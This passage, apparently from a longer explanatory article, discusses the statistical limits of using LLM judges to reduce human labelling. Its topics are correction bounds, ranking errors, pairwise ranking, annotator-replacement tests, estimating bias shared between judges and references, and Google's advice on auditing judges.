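In the example with 200 labels, the panel's 10,000 verdicts were worth about 110 more. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such savings are limited. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels, a correction can make the labels worth at most

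1 / (1 − *r*²)

times as many, however many verdicts the judge gives. They then proved that *r*² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case the correction can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The result applies when verdicts are pass-or-fail, the labels are chosen at random, and the correction is unbiased and uses no outside knowledge of the judge's error rates. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts match the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

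This is because a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes at least as many can't identify them cleanly. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Only half of the answers it fails are bad, *r*² is 0.44, and the trusted labels are worth 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 bad answers and fails 50 good ones, they are worth only 1.25 times as many. As the model gets closer to perfect, the best case approaches a factor of two but never reaches it.

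A judge's high rate of agreement with the trusted labels doesn't guarantee that using it will reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and a judge passes 97 percent of its answers at random, the judge will match the labels 94 percent of the time. The judge's average verdict is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

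High agreement with the labels doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that matches the labels on 85 percent of answers can overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by up to 15. Without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 30 points between two models' scores guarantees that they are ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points.

Dorner and colleagues also give a case in which the judge reverses the ranking. The judge marks 100 two-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. One model gets those 80 questions right plus five more, and another gets them right plus 15 more. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong and the remaining wrong answers as right, because they match its own. It therefore gives the models 95 and 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

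In tests on MMLU, the best possible gain was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even when the judge was better than the model it judged. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The proof applies to any source of cheap verdicts, so a panel counts as a single judge. A panel therefore raises the limit only if it is more accurate than the model. Kohli's nine judges together were hardly more accurate than the best of them alone.

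### Ways around the limit

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the bound for prediction-powered correction rises from two to four. Judges can also report a probability instead of pass or fail. On MMLU, this raised the gain with Llama 3.1 405B as judge, to slightly more than two when the model being judged was 5 percent less accurate than Llama. It did not raise the gain with the stronger Claude 3.5 as judge.

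Another approach is to use what is known about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates at which a judge passes good and bad answers into the estimate. Suppose earlier tests show that a judge passes 88 to 92 percent of good answers and 35 to 45 percent of bad ones. If it passes 75 percent of a new model's answers, between 64 and 75 percent of them are good, apart from sampling error. This method needs no new labels, but it relies on the constancy that Vossler and colleagues describe, because the judge must treat the new model's answers as it treated those of earlier models.

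People can also save labels by choosing what to label. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) ranks models with a sorting algorithm that collects human votes on one pair at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Each model in a pair has a running total that starts at 1. In a simple version, a vote for the model multiplies its total by 1.4 and a vote against multiplies it by 0.6. If the model is no better than its rival, its total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the method can declare a model the winner once its total reaches 20. This takes about 36 votes if the model wins 70 percent of the time. If it wins only 55 percent of the time, it takes about 600, even with multipliers suited to the smaller lead.

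To speed this up, a language model predicts which prompts are most likely to bring out a clear human preference. Its predictions affect only which prompts people see, and the method adjusts for that choice, so a poor prediction can waste votes but doesn't raise the risk of declaring the wrong winner. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the full evaluation budget. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which concerns estimating a model's score from randomly chosen labels. The sorting method only has to determine which model is better, and it uses few votes on pairs that are easy to separate.

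### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

Labelled items can also help decide whether an AI judge is good enough to do a human rater's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters. It leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. This compares the judge and the person with the same ratings, as in the fairer comparisons by He and colleagues.

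The test counts the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Because the judge is cheaper, it gets an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 0.2 for expert raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes against a rater if its share plus the allowance is significantly higher than the rater's share. The test repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge may replace the humans if it passes against at least half of them.

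Suppose that on 200 items the judge is closer 24 times, the rater is closer 44 times, and they tie on the other 132. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.78 and the rater's is 0.88. The judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.007) but fails with an allowance of 0.1. So a judge can pass against experts while being clearly worse, and the user has to decide whether the saving justifies the drop in quality.

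A judge can pass the test and still be unsafe for ranking models. The test counts how often the judge is further from the other raters than a person is, but it doesn't check whether the judge's mistakes favour a particular model.

### When the labels share the judges' bias

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. The panel in the earlier example passed 80 percent of answers and was 12 points too generous. If the people who wrote the labels were 6 points too generous, the panel's measured error would be only 6 points, and the corrected rate would be 74 percent instead of 68. The interval around that rate would not account for the error in the labels.

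The problem is worse when models supply the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a test suite of 54 code directories, but people had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those human scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with the reference is mostly agreement with another model. In SynthAVE, Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels without further checks because a panel's majority agreed with them. If the labels are the panel's own majority verdicts, the measured error is zero and the correction changes nothing.

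Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to measure how much bias the judges and the labels share. It requires at least two judges and two separate sets of reference scores, neither of which has to be clean. Each judge's score is again the sum of quality, shared bias and the judge's own error. Each reference score is

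quality + *b* × shared bias + the reference's own error.

A clean reference has a *b* of 0, and one that is as biased as the judges has a *b* of 1. Let *K* be the covariance between two judges' scores, *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> the covariances between the judges' average and each reference, and *P* the covariance between the two references. Then

variance of quality = (*KP* − *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>) / (*K* + *P* − *M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>).

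In the earlier bias panel, quality had a variance of 0.2 and shared bias a variance of 0.6. The judges' scores alone could not distinguish this panel from one with no shared bias. Adding two references with *b* values of 0.25 and 0.5 gives covariances of *K* = 0.8, *M*<sub>1</sub> = 0.35, *M*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and *P* = 0.275. From these, the formula gives the correct quality variance, 0.045/0.225 = 0.2. An analyst who assumed that the first reference was free of the shared bias would have estimated 0.35.

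If all four covariances are 0.8, however, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens when there is no shared bias or when both references share it in full. The method therefore can't distinguish these two cases, which users would most like to tell apart, and its estimates become very uncertain as a reference gets close to sharing all of the bias.

The method also assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality, and equally strongly to a single shared bias. If the judges share another error, for example because they all received the same instructions, the method will usually make a contaminated reference look cleaner than it is. If a bias affects judges and references equally, the method counts it as quality. And if all the scores are on coarse scales, such as one to five, the data can't determine how contaminated a reference is. In one example, correlations of 0.30 and 0.80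 between a reference's errors and the shared bias both fit the same data exactly.

Sunkavalli's preliminary test checks whether all pairs of judges have similar covariances, as the model requires. Both real panels failed it, one made up of three people rating 431 stories and the other of six AI judges from different providers marking 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. For the AI panel, Sunkavalli constructed three references whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. The method estimated these correlations as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Rescaling each judge by its response to quality changed the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but the rescaling used the known answers. No real panel has yet passed the preliminary test, so for now the method is more useful for detecting that its assumptions fail than for measuring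 contamination.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing AI judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The first part is to give a judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests the scoring instructions are too vague.

The second part of Google's advice is to compare the judge with human experts, using statistics corrected for chance, such as kappa. Without the correction, a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good, even if it misses the bad ones. The advice is sound, but kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs or which models benefit. The user can learn both from the same human labels by also calculating the judge's average error for each model.

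The third part is to use several judges. One option is to have each judge score a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Another is to run at least two different models on the same output and compare their scores. Google says this can reveal a decline in judging quality without immediate human review. A fall in agreement is a useful warning, but the models can also agree when both are wrong, because they may share a bias.

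A separate Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, recommends checking a judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is enough to catch a badly broken judge, but too few to measure precisely how often a good judge agrees with people. If a judge matches people on 45 of 50 examples, its true rate of agreement could be from about 79 to 96 percent. It is harder still to tell how often a judge misses bad outputs when few of the examples are bad. If five of the 50 outputs are bad, a judge that misses 30 percent of bad outputs has a one-in-six chance of catching all five.
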